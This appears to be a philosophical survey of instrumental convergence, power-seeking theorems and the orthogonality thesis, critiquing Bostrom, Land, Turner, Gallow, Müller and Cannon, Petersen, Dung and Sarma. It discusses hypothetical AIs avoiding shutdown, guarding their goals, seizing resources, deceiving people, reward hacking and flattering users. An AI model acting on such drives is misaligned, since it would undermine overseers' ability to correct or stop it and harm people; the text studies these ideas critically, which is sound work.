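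Yudkowsky suspected that Mijic hadn't noticed this because he had only considered attractive examples, such as creativity. Eliminating one's rivals could also be useful for many goals, but few people would list it as an objective value. Anyone who leaves it out is using a standard other than usefulness to decide which useful things are good.

His main objection is to the word "objective". Once we fix how to weigh possible minds and classify their actions, the question "How many agents would do this as a means?" has a definite answer that doesn't depend on who asks it, but so do many other questions. Yudkowsky imagines creatures called Pebblesorters, who care only about whether the number of pebbles in a heap is prime. A Pebblesorter will reject a heap of 91 because 91 is 7 times 13. No one can dispute the arithmetic, but we can still ask why it matters whether a heap is prime, just as we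 can ask why it matters whether a means is universal. People who find universality compelling are relying on a value of their own, and an agent that cared only about paperclips would be unmoved.

A moral realist might object that a claim can be true even if some minds aren't moved by it. That is right, and Yudkowsky doesn't think a standard must persuade every possible mind to be correct. But Mijic offered universality as the reason to adopt his values. If he has to add that universality matters, he needs an argument for that, and counting agents isn't one. Mijic later accepted most of the criticism, including the point that a preference for universal values is itself a preference that someone could reject.

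### Land's claim that only the means survive

The philosopher Nick Land went further than Mijic, who had thought we ought to adopt universally useful means as final values. In blog posts from the 2010s, Land argued that these means are the only final values that matter in the long run. He claims that nature has never produced a final value except by exaggerating something useful, and that the most important of Omohundro's drives is the one to become more intelligent. He thinks an intelligence that puts all its effort into improving itself will outcompete one that also has to serve some outside purpose. He therefore expects other goals to disappear as intelligence grows, and he sees complaints that this would be bad for humanity as expressions of fear, not arguments.

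His account of where values come from doesn't support this conclusion. Curiosity may have evolved because it helped animals find food, but people now study distant galaxies, which doesn't help them find food. If evolution turned a useful tendency into something people value for its own sake, then final goals can extend beyond their original uses. That is evidence that evolution can produce new ends, but it doesn't show that those ends are illusory or about to vanish.

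Land also has to explain why an intelligent agent would give up its goal. The collector could spend years improving its mind because a cleverer collector will find more stamps. Until it was ready to buy stamps, it might look just like an agent that valued intelligence for its own sake. Keeping one's final goals is also supposed to be a useful means to most goals. If the collector tends to keep its goals as well as pursue the other useful means, its growing intelligence should make it better at protecting its interest in stamps.

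Land has a better argument from competition. While the collector works on its album, a rival can improve itself, and over a long enough contest even a small handicap could matter. But this depends on the contest continuing. An agent that became powerful enough to stop its rivals could then do as it liked, and a group of agents could agree to limit competition among themselves, much as a body's immune system limits what its cells and parasites can do. Land might doubt that such limits would last, but that is a prediction about power and doesn't follow from the nature of intelligence.

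Even if Land's prediction came true, that wouldn't show that intelligence was the only thing worth valuing. If a weed drives out every other plant in a garden, it doesn't follow that the gardener should have wanted the weed. Land accepts the label "Social Darwinist" and holds that humans have no standpoint outside evolution from which to judge it. But if all our standards come from evolution, so does his standard for ranking intelligence above everything else, and he needs some reason to prefer it to the others.

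### Whether an agent must keep its goal

Mijic and Land both assume that instrumental rationality requires certain means. Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler question this for one of the most plausible candidates, keeping one's final goal. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), they argue that an agent can abandon that goal without being instrumentally irrational.

In a simplified version of one of their examples, Marian intends to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. She will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button on the first day. She paints all day but doesn't press it, and on the second day she stops painting. There seems to be no time at which she has a goal and fails to take the means to it, because she was painting on the first day and no longer had the goal on the second.

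The obvious reply is that she neglects it when she decides not to press the button. At that moment she still wants a blue wall, and she knows there won't be one unless she presses the button. If she had thrown away her paint that evening, we would call her irrational without waiting to see whether she could finish the next day.

Southan, Ward and Semler answer that the goal is a special kind of means. It is normally irrational to make sure that you will later lack something you need for your goal. But if you will lack the goal itself, you will never fail to achieve a goal that you have at the time. Marian is no longer aiming for a blue wall when the wall goes unpainted.

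This answer makes irrationality depend on failing to achieve one's end, when it should depend on failing to take the means. If the stamp collector refuses to write to the dealer and the stamp arrives anyway through a clerical error, the collector has achieved its end but was still incoherent when it refused. So it doesn't help Marian that she will never fail at a goal she still has, because all evening she intends the wall to be blue, believes that pressing the button is necessary, and doesn't intend to press it.

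The argument works better if Marian drops the goal immediately. On the wide-scope reading, which Broome defended, an agent can satisfy the means-end principle by giving up its end. Marian could therefore decide at noon that she doesn't care about the wall and put down her brush. She would never have the goal while refusing the means or letting the goal lapse, which is what the principle forbids. On a narrow-scope reading, she would have to do what preserving the goal required for as long as she had it, so deciding to drop it would be a mistake.

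The three philosophers agree that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it, so an agent can have a good instrumental reason to keep it. They deny only that dropping the goal is instrumentally irrational, and they don't predict that agents will drop their goals. They also allow that an agent might have non-instrumental reasons to keep a goal. For example, someone who believes that murder is wrong has a moral reason not to become a person who wants to murder.

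What an agent does in practice may depend on how it evaluates the future. Let V₀ be the agent's present way of valuing states of the world, Vₜ the way it will value them at a later time t, and sₜ the state of the world at t. One agent might choose whatever maximises the expected value of

Σ V₀(sₜ),

and another whatever maximises the expected value of

Σ Vₜ(sₜ).

An agent that uses the first formula judges every future by what it wants today, so it will usually protect its goals. An agent that uses the second has a reason to adopt goals that are easy to satisfy. The collector could decide to want only the stamps it already has. Most people who find goal preservation obvious are probably imagining the first kind of agent. That may be the more natural way to have a goal, but the requirement to take the means to one's ends doesn't rule out the second.

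### Gallow's randomly chosen desires

Gallow tests the instrumental convergence thesis by asking what we could predict about a superintelligent agent, Sia, if we knew nothing about its desires. He represents its desires with a function D that assigns a number to each possible world, or way things might turn out. The better a world satisfies Sia's desires, the higher its number. Sia chooses the act with the highest expected utility, calculated from these numbers.

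Gallow then supposes that chance determines the function D. We expect every world to satisfy Sia equally well, each world is as likely to fall short of this expectation by any given amount as to exceed it by that amount, and knowing how much Sia likes one world doesn't help us predict how much Sia likes the others. He proves that Sia is then equally likely to prefer either of any two acts. If Sia must choose between seizing a country's power stations and taking up gardening, we should give even odds. With more than two options the odds can differ, but when Sia's choice affects which worlds could result, every option has some chance of being chosen. In a choice among four acts, each has at least a 12.5% chance.

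Gallow nevertheless finds three biases. One favours acts that leave less to chance, if the value of each world follows the same bell curve. An act certain to produce one world is as good or bad as that world. An act that might produce any of four worlds, with equal probability, averages their values, so its expected utility varies only half as much. The certain act is more likely to be the best of several options, and also the worst. In one example with three acts, the probabilities of being chosen are about 38%, 33% and 29%. This bias doesn't obviously favour anything on Bostrom's list. Becoming more intelligent may even leave more to chance, since Sia can't foresee what it will choose afterwards.

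Another bias favours keeping one's desires. Suppose Sia can keep its desires and then choose between two prizes, or change them in a way that will make it choose the first prize. The three possible results are keeping its desires and getting the first prize, keeping them and getting the second, and changing them and getting the first. If Sia's liking for each result comes from the same distribution, each is equally likely to be its favourite. Two of the three involve keeping its desires, so it will keep them with a probability of two-thirds. Gallow thinks something similar will happen in many other decisions, but not all. For example, if Sia wants only to press a certain button as often as possible, and pressing it changes what Sia wants, changing its desires is the best way to satisfy its current ones.

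The remaining bias favours acts that allow more choices later. Suppose Sia can take a prize today, which ends the game, or wait and choose one of nine others. Today's prize has only a one-in-ten chance of being Sia's favourite, so Sia will probably wait. But the act that allows more choices can also be more dangerous. In another of Gallow's examples, Sia can choose a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette. If it plays and survives, it faces the same choice again. More of its possible plans begin with a round of roulette, so an agent that makes a plan and sticks to it is more likely to play.

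These biases make some choices more likely than others without making them likely. Someone asked to name a number up to a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but will probably say neither. Gallow concludes that Bostrom's thesis contains some truth but doesn't show that catastrophe is the default result of creating a superintelligent agent.

Gallow's model is a good test of whether rationality alone produces shared means, but it leaves out most of what we ordinarily call goals. The stamp collector values two worlds equally if its album holds the same stamps in both. In the model, the chance that two worlds have exactly the same value is zero, so Sia is certain not to be such a collector. Sia is more likely to have unrelated opinions about worlds that differ by a single blade of grass. Resources may do little for such an agent, though they help with many goals that a person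 could state in a sentence. Bostrom could therefore say that agents with simple goals converge more than Gallow's result suggests, but he would then have to assume something about what agents want rather than deriving convergence from rationality alone.

### What the power-seeking theorems count

Alexander Turner and colleagues, in "Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" (2021), proved theorems that many people cite as support for instrumental convergence. Their model, which Thorstad sets out, has an agent moving between a finite number of states. Each state gives the agent a reward, and the agent discounts later rewards by a factor γ at every step. They define the power of a state s as

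Power(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

Here V*(s, γ) is the greatest total of discounted rewards the agent can collect from s onwards, and R(s) is the reward for s itself. The definition subtracts R(s) because power concerns the future. E is an average over the rewards the agent might have, and the fraction keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. Roughly, a state has power if it puts an agent in a good position to achieve whatever goals the agent might have.

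The theorems compare states by the paths open from them. If the paths from one state include a copy of those from another, allowing for some relabelling, then the state with more paths has at least as much power for "most" rewards, and moving towards it tends to be the best choice. To see what "most" means, suppose a patient agent can shut down for good or enter a room with two states, either of which it can stay in. The rewards 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to shutdown and the two states in six ways. Shutdown gets the 3 in only two of them, and in the other four the agent does better to enter the room. Turner and his colleagues conclude that optimal agents tend to avoid being shut down, and they conjecture that very patient ones will accumulate resources at the expense of others.

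Thorstad objects that the conjecture goes well beyond the theorems. An agent that wanted to save the whales would also seek power in the theorems' sense, since it would want to be well placed to save them. And an agent's reluctance to shut down doesn't imply that it would disempower humanity to stay on.

He also shows that the result depends on how we count states. We could replace the single shutdown state with a large network of states called Dreamland, which the agent can never leave and where it does only harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has enough states, the same theorem implies that most agents will tend to go there. If that is true, engineers have an easy way to make agents harmless. If it isn't, because a sensible agent would regard all those states as much the same, then we also can't conclude much from the fact that shutdown is one state and the room contains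 two. Maurice's holidays raised the same problem, which is that we can't count an agent's options until we know which differences between them it cares about.

Finally, Thorstad doubts that counting possible rewards shows how likely an agent is to have them. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping these numbers gives the values of a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become one. If we add blackmail and murder to his options, most ways of shuffling the values favour a crime, but he is no more likely to commit one. Similarly, an agent trained to value certain things needn't be lucky to have avoided every other arrangement of its values. This is a strong objection to treating the theorems as predictions. It doesn't show that training will give agents good values, which is an empirical question that counting possible rewards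 can't answer.

### From shared means to shared norms

Instrumental convergence assumes that capable agents will take the means to their ends, so it isn't evidence for that claim, though it is sometimes treated as such. Bostrom needs the assumption to get from "money would help the collector" to "the collector will probably seek money". He adds a prediction about which means agents will seek, and that prediction becomes more reliable as we learn more about their goals and circumstances. For example, we can predict that an agent with a lifelong project and many enemies will try to stay alive, but we can predict much less about one that only wants to deliver some milk.

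The fact that a means serves many ends does little to support the authority claim. The thief could use a ladder for burglary or for cleaning his gutters. If he ought to clean the gutters, he may have a reason to get the ladder, but that reason comes from what he ought to do with it. Anyone with at least one worthwhile end may likewise have some reason to want money, health and time. That might include nearly every human being, but the reason depends on the worth of their ends, so an agent whose only end was worthless wouldn't have it.

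The content claim requires agents to have certain ends, not just to find certain things useful as means. The collector has an instrumental reason to look after itself only until the last stamp is in the album, while someone committed to prudence still has a reason to care about the day after that. A shared need for resources also doesn't commit agents to respecting each other. If the collector and its rival both want money to buy the same stamp, the collector has a reason to make sure its rival has less.

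## Whether greater intelligence would correct an agent's ends (from 2012)

Even if capable agents tend to seek money and time, they can use them for pointless or terrible purposes. In the same paper that set out instrumental convergence, Bostrom denied that we can count on greater intelligence to correct this. Many people expect a sufficiently intelligent agent to notice that its purposes are bad and choose better ones. They think the stamp collector, for example, would eventually see that other things matter besides stamps if it became far cleverer than any human.

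### The orthogonality thesis

In his orthogonality thesis, Bostrom claims that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. He pictures a graph with intelligence on one axis and goals on the other, where each point is a possible agent. He says "more or less" because a very simple mind may not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent agent with an urgent desire to be stupid wouldn't stay intelligent for long. The thesis concerns only which agents are possible, and doesn't imply that engineers could easily give a superintelligent agent whatever goal they liked.

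One objection is that a highly intelligent agent would learn what it ought to do and, if moral beliefs are enough to motivate action, would do it. Hume's view that beliefs alone never motivate would block this objection, but Bostrom doesn't want to rely on it. He points out that an agent might have a stronger desire that overrides its moral beliefs, or might be very intelligent without ever acquiring those beliefs. It might even be so alien that it had nothing like human beliefs and desires. Even if moral facts move everyone who fully comprehends them, an agent could plan superbly but lack the faculty for comprehending them.

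These replies depend on Bostrom's narrow use of "intelligence" to mean skill at predicting, planning and choosing means. Parfit's man who ignores future Tuesdays could have as much of this skill as anyone, whether or not his preferences are irrational. The thesis therefore leaves the authority claim open. A moral realist can accept that the collector could be brilliant and never give up stamps, while holding that it ought to give them up for something better. Someone who thinks all reasons come from desires can accept the thesis too. Having a skill also doesn't give anyone a reason to use it, so an expert lockpicker doesn't have a reason to pick locks just because of that skill.

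Stuart Armstrong, in *General purpose intelligence* (2013), argues for the thesis more directly. He sets aside goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals so complicated that an agent would need years to check them. For the rest, he starts with AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that pursues any goal it is given but needs far more computing power than any real machine could have. Armstrong then imagines an agent like AIXI that has some goal G and tries to design a machine that could exist in our world and pursue G effectively. If the agent could succeed, an intelligent machine with goal G is possible. Anyone who denies that such a machine is possible has to say that the ideal agent would fail, and that a human society would also fail if it worked on the problem for a million years.

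Armstrong also gives a more familiar example. People will do almost anything with a gun to their heads, and the gun doesn't make them less intelligent. A designer could build the threat and the threatened planner into a single machine, which would then skilfully pursue whatever goal the threat enforced.

People who expect intelligence to bring morality usually need convergence, the claim that every superintelligence humans could build would end up with one of a small set of goals. Showing that a few goals are impossible would not be enough. Armstrong replies that designers with immoral goals would do all they could to prevent convergence, and the claim implies that they would always fail. He also asks why, if machines' goals can drift away from what their designers wanted, they should all drift to the same place. He suspects that convergence sounds plausible only when we talk about "rational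 beings", since hardly anyone would expect all "superefficient algorithms" to perform the same task.

This puts a heavy burden on anyone who believes in convergence. But AIXI takes its goal as given, so anyone who argues from AIXI assumes that an agent can be highly intelligent without being able to question its goal. Some critics reject that assumption.

### Stepping back from the game

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, examine an argument that uses the orthogonality thesis to show that AI threatens human survival. As they reconstruct it, the first premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and the second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. They accept both premises but think the conclusion doesn't follow, because "intelligence" changes its meaning between them. The first premise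 is about general intelligence like our own, but more of it, while the second is only about instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good ways of reaching a given goal.

Müller and Cannon then try using one meaning of "intelligence" throughout. If both premises are about general intelligence, orthogonality looks doubtful, because humans can reflect on their goals. Someone brought up to count grains of sand could come to reject that goal, so a mind that far surpassed ours should be able to do the same. If both premises are about instrumental intelligence, it is unclear why the machine would be dangerous. An ordinary chess program has no information about anything outside the board. To threaten anyone, it would have to recognise that it needs electricity and that people might cut off the supply, which means considering the world beyond the game. Müller and Cannon see no reason why a machine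 that could do this couldn't also reflect on its goal. They find it arbitrary to suppose that a superintelligent Go player could think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off" but not "Some things are more important than me winning at Go".

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the argument needs only instrumental intelligence. He agrees that a superintelligent agent could reflect on its final goal, though he isn't sure how often it would. But the agent needs a criterion to compare its goal with another, and it still has the old goal during the comparison. If a machine built to maximise paperclips considers preserving ecosystems instead, it will judge the two goals by which would lead to more paperclips. It will normally keep its goal. Häggström allows for odd exceptions. A more powerful AI might threaten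 to destroy the machine and every paperclip it found unless the machine switched to preserving ecosystems, and promise to maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips if it did. The machine would then change its goal for the sake of the paperclips.

This gives a principled reason for the line that Müller and Cannon find arbitrary. Thinking about electricity helps the Go player win, but thinking about whether winning matters usually doesn't. Häggström adds that the machine could consider any thought we can, but wouldn't accept every thought it considered. A more intelligent agent is less likely, for example, to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese. He thinks the Go player would likewise reject "Killing all humans has negative utility, everything else being equal", because to the Go player "negative utility" means fewer wins. That is unconvincing, because an agent clever enough to deceive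 people would know that they aren't talking about Go when they condemn killing. It would be simpler to say that the Go player understands them but doesn't care.

Häggström also finds a weakness in his own position. A biologist once asked him why the paperclip machine couldn't just see that ecosystems matter more. He answered that if it switched for that reason, its goal must always have been different, such as making paperclips until something worthier came along. He now admits that this answer is somewhat circular, because it assumes that agents can have fixed final goals, which his opponents doubt. He thinks the opponents would be right if there were objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent could learn them, and any such agent that knew them had to act on them. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". Intermediate cases are also possible, in which reflection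 leads agents to one of several stable goals depending on where they start.

### What counts as a paperclip

Müller and Cannon's Go player supposedly also can't have the thought that consistent goals are better than inconsistent ones. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, argues that a superintelligence would have to reason in roughly this way just to find out what its goal was.

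Suppose a company tells its machine to maximise paperclips. No programmer could specify in advance everything that counts as a paperclip, such as whether to include staples, clips 20 nanometres long, or clips that can never hold paper because the machine has used up all the paper. The machine would have to learn the details of its goal, which seems impossible because of what Petersen calls Hume's dilemma. If the machine judges its goal by some further standard, meeting that standard was its real goal all along. If it has no such standard, any change it makes to its goal is arbitrary.

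People do seem to reason about their ends. When Scrooge comes to value good cheer over money, we could say that he has found a better end, or that he always wanted to be happy and has found a better means. Petersen thinks there is no sharp difference between the two, because much of our reasoning about ends consists of making vague ends more specific. He proposes overall coherence as the standard for this reasoning. Coherence can guide a machine, for instance by ruling out a plan to make paperclips from a material that the machine believes doesn't exist, but it is too formal to be a goal itself.

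Petersen doesn't claim that coherence is enough for morality, since Gibbard's Caligula might be coherent. He adds some beliefs he expects any superintelligence to have about itself. An agent with long-term plans has to be able to rely on its future selves. He illustrates this with Hortense, Sharon Street's more detailed version of Parfit's man. Hortense books a painful operation for a Tuesday to save a little on the anaesthetic, but she knows she will try to cancel when the day comes. She has to consider hiring thugs to drag her there, so she hardly seems to be a single agent. The boundary between one agent and another is even harder to draw for software that can copy and rewrite itself. Petersen therefore expects such a machine to care whether later systems continue its goal, not whether they are strictly the same agent. He uses Bostrom's term "teleological thread" for a series of agents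 connected in this way.

The paperclip machine directs its successors towards its own goal, so Petersen argues that it should recognise that its human designers directed it towards theirs. They wanted paperclips that people could use, which requires leaving some people and some paper. The designers are connected to other people in the same way, so the machine would look for a goal that fits everyone's goals together. Petersen thinks this search is plausibly the same thing as ethical reasoning.

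The designers' intentions matter while the machine is working out what its goal is. If a company built a stamp-collecting machine without telling it whether forgeries count, the machine would be sensible to ask what the company had in mind. But the company's wishes are evidence about which stamps to collect, and the machine needn't take on the company's other concerns. An agent that wants its successors to follow its wishes also needn't follow those of its predecessors.

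Extending the argument from the designers to everyone else is even harder. A shared goal holds a thread together, and the collector's rival wants the last stamp for itself. Petersen answers that until agents have settled their goals, there is no fact about who shares a thread with whom. But then it also isn't a fact that the collector shares one with its rival. And if there is no sharp line between an agent's future self and other people, the agent could care less about its own future instead of more about them.

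Petersen puts the chance that superintelligences would automatically be ethical at about 30%. He also allows an exception for machines whose goals are simple enough to specify completely, such as making clips from one alloy in one exact shape. He is inclined to doubt that a machine with such a goal could be genuinely intelligent, but if it could, he says, "we would still be in serious trouble".

### Knowing what is right and caring about it

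Moral learning might also come with learning in general. Railton (2020), in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, describes sensitivity to ethical concerns as a reliable capacity to detect ethically relevant features of a situation and respond to them appropriately. He suggests that this capacity may develop together with the capacity to respond to evidence, citing cognitive deficits in psychopaths as support. If so, engineers might not be able to remove a system's ethical responsiveness without seriously damaging its ability to solve problems. This suggestion is compatible with the orthogonality thesis, since Railton doesn't claim that every possible superintelligence would be moral. But it would make the thesis less worrying, because highly capable systems would tend to be moral by default.

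A swindler also needs to detect ethically relevant features. He has to notice that a widow is lonely, that she trusts him, and that losing her savings would ruin her. He responds wrongly to these facts, but not because he has failed to learn something. Railton therefore needs evidence that general learning depends on responding appropriately to such features as well as on noticing them. Research on psychopaths might provide some, but only about how human minds develop, and artificial minds may develop differently.

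*Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (Dung, 2024) defends Bostrom with a similar distinction: the orthogonality thesis separates intelligence from final goals, not from moral understanding. A superintelligence might write the best ethics papers in the world and still want only paperclips. Dung answers the objection that humans often revise their final goals by suggesting that our real final goals may be basic drives, like those for food and oxygen, which we don't revise. That suggestion is doubtful, since hunger strikers have died for causes they adopted on reflection. His other reply, that goals and reasoning may be connected in humans but not in machines, is safer.

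The online essay *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* makes the realist case against separating intelligence from ends, though it still gives the thesis about a 50% chance of being true. If some ends really are worth pursuing, a mind far better at reasoning than ours should discover which ones. To take over the world, it would have to know calculus and understand why there can't be married bachelors, and if it can discover abstract truths like these, it might discover moral ones too. Humans evolved to reproduce, but general reasoning lets us question our evolved desires. Being able to imagine a brilliant machine that never questions its goal of making paperclips doesn't show that a superintelligence would be like that, since we can also imagine a brilliant reasoner who rejects evolution, and we don't expect a superintelligence to do so.

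The essay quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson on a machine that masters moral philosophy to deceive people but never uses it to question its own goal: "I acknowledge that this is possible. I deny that it's trivial." Dung mentions another of Aaronson's observations, that very few great scientists supported the Nazis.

The comparison with calculus is weaker than it looks, because a machine needs correct calculus to build good factories but doesn't need correct beliefs about the value of pleasure to make paperclips. It might still learn moral truths as a by-product of learning to reason well, but getting from knowing them to caring about them is harder. The essay's answer is that a fully rational agent would care. On some versions of realism that is true by definition, but "fully rational" then means more than being good at planning. Someone still has to show that making a machine better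 at planning would also make it rational in this fuller sense.

Wright and Sparks (2023), in *Toward Substantive Models of Rational Agency in the Design of Autonomous AI*, would call a machine "intelligent" only if it does what there is good reason to do. By this definition, Bostrom's thesis is false, but a machine that pursued pointless ends with great skill would be just as hard to stop. They also want researchers to start designing machines that reason about which ends are good, which suggests they don't expect this ability to come automatically with skill at choosing means.

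On a strong version of moral internalism, anyone who sincerely judges that they morally ought to do something is motivated to do it. If there are also moral truths that a superintelligence would know, it seems that it would have to be motivated to act on them. Dung notes that both moral realism and internalism have a good deal of support. In a 2020 survey, about 65% of metaethicists accepted or leaned towards realism, and about 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism. He thinks, though, that realists are less likely than others to be internalists. However, many internalists claim only that psychologically normal or rational people are motivated by their moral judgements, and a machine might be neither.

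Dung argues that even strong internalism doesn't help. Suppose a professor gives excellent moral advice but feels no inclination to follow it. Strong internalists accept that she could exist, but say she isn't sincerely judging that she ought to do anything, because she is using moral words without meaning them or lacks the concepts. Dung finds it "not comforting" that they would say the same about a machine that announced that killing is wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips.

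A realist could answer that such a machine lacks a concept that humans have, and so isn't superintelligent. But the machine might still accurately predict what people who have the concept will say and do. To show that the machine would be less capable, the realist would need something like Railton's claim that moral responsiveness and general learning depend on each other.

Dung also points to reinforcement learning, a method used to train many AI systems, in which developers specify a reward and the system learns to get as much of it as possible. They can use almost any reward, including a foolish one. Some systems trained on video games learned to score by moving in circles forever. Dung takes this as some evidence that skill and goals vary independently, though he leaves open whether any reward at all could produce the wide range of abilities that a superintelligence would need. A system's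 eventual goal may not closely match the reward, but a mismatch wouldn't make the goal any better.

Even if the realist is right, the outcome might not suit us. Häggström recalls Bostrom's discussion of what would happen if pleasure were the only good. A machine that acted on this truth would convert all the matter it could, including human brains, into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram. Bostrom suggested that, as a compromise, the machine could leave us the Milky Way. The realist accepts that if killing us were objectively good, the machine should do it.

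### Whether an optimiser can respond to norms

Most of these arguments assume that an artificial agent could follow a moral norm if it cared to. Sarma (2026), in *Agency and Architectural Limits*, denies this for systems that work entirely by optimisation, including language models trained on human feedback. Sarma argues that an agent must be something that norms can govern, so these systems are only instruments. On this view, they would not be at fault for pursuing bad ends, though they could do just as much damage as an agent.

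Sarma gives two conditions for being governed by norms. The first, "incommensurability", is that the system must treat some boundaries as absolute, so that nothing can outweigh them. The second, "apophatic responsiveness", is that it must stop when a boundary is under threat. This requires an alarm that responds to the boundary itself, not to a comparison of expected rewards, and that interrupts the system directly instead of adjusting its calculations. When an aircraft's instruments give conflicting readings in a storm, the autopilot goes on calculating, but a human pilot stops because it would be wrong to carry on. Sarma argues that the alarm can't work by inference, because a system whose reasoning had broken down would be using the same reasoning to check itself. A second reasoner could check the first, but it would need checking too, and so on without end.

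Sarma argues that optimisers fail both conditions. Developers who train a language model on human feedback combine accuracy, politeness and everything else they want into a single score. If accuracy is worth 100 points, Sarma says, the model will give it up for 101 points of user satisfaction. And because the model always looks for the highest-scoring output, it never stops on the ground that continuing is forbidden. Sarma thinks this explains why models flatter users and invent facts, and concludes that training can't fix either problem.

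But a single score doesn't have to put every boundary up for sale. Suppose an answer's score is

S = 100a + s,

where a is 1 if the answer is accurate and 0 if it isn't, and s, the user's satisfaction, ranges from 0 to 10. An accurate answer scores at least 100 and an inaccurate one at most 10, so no amount of satisfaction can make up for a known inaccuracy. The boundary gives way only when the system is uncertain. An answer that has a 95% chance of being accurate and would delight the user has an expected score of 105, which beats a certainly accurate answer that gives no satisfaction. But people who refuse to lie also accept some risk of saying something false.

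A system could rank answers by accuracy first and use satisfaction only to break ties. This ranking would violate the continuity axiom of expected utility theory, but the system would still choose the answer it ranked highest. Sarma objects that such a system must at some point stop improving accuracy and turn to satisfaction, which reveals the rate at which it trades one for the other. The objection doesn't apply to an all-or-nothing boundary, because once every remaining option respects the boundary, there is nothing left to improve.

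The conditions for the alarm seem both too weak and too strong. A fuse responds to a limit, compares no rewards and interrupts the current directly, yet norms don't govern a toaster that has one. Sarma could insist that the alarm must detect that something is *normatively* wrong, but then the account presupposes the ability it is meant to explain. People often discover by inference that they are breaking a norm, for example when they work out that they have made two promises they can't both keep. Some norms also require action, and an alarm that stopped the stamp collector would leave the letter unwritten. The regress doesn't show that the alarm must be non-inferential either, since alarms that don't reason can also fail, and a separate checker would be enough if it were reliable enough.

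Sarma's answer to an objection about humans also weakens the case against language models. The objection is that evolution optimised us for reproduction, so norms can't govern us either. Sarma replies that evolution produced mechanisms that now run by their own logic, without calculating what would help us reproduce. That seems right, but the same may be true of a trained model. Developers adjust it until its answers earn high rewards, but the finished model needn't calculate rewards when it answers. Whether it has anything like Sarma's alarm then depends on what training has produced. Bad behaviour can't settle this in the way Sarma suggests, because Sarma counts a person's failure to stop at a boundary as a lapse but takes the same failure in a model as proof that it never could have stopped.
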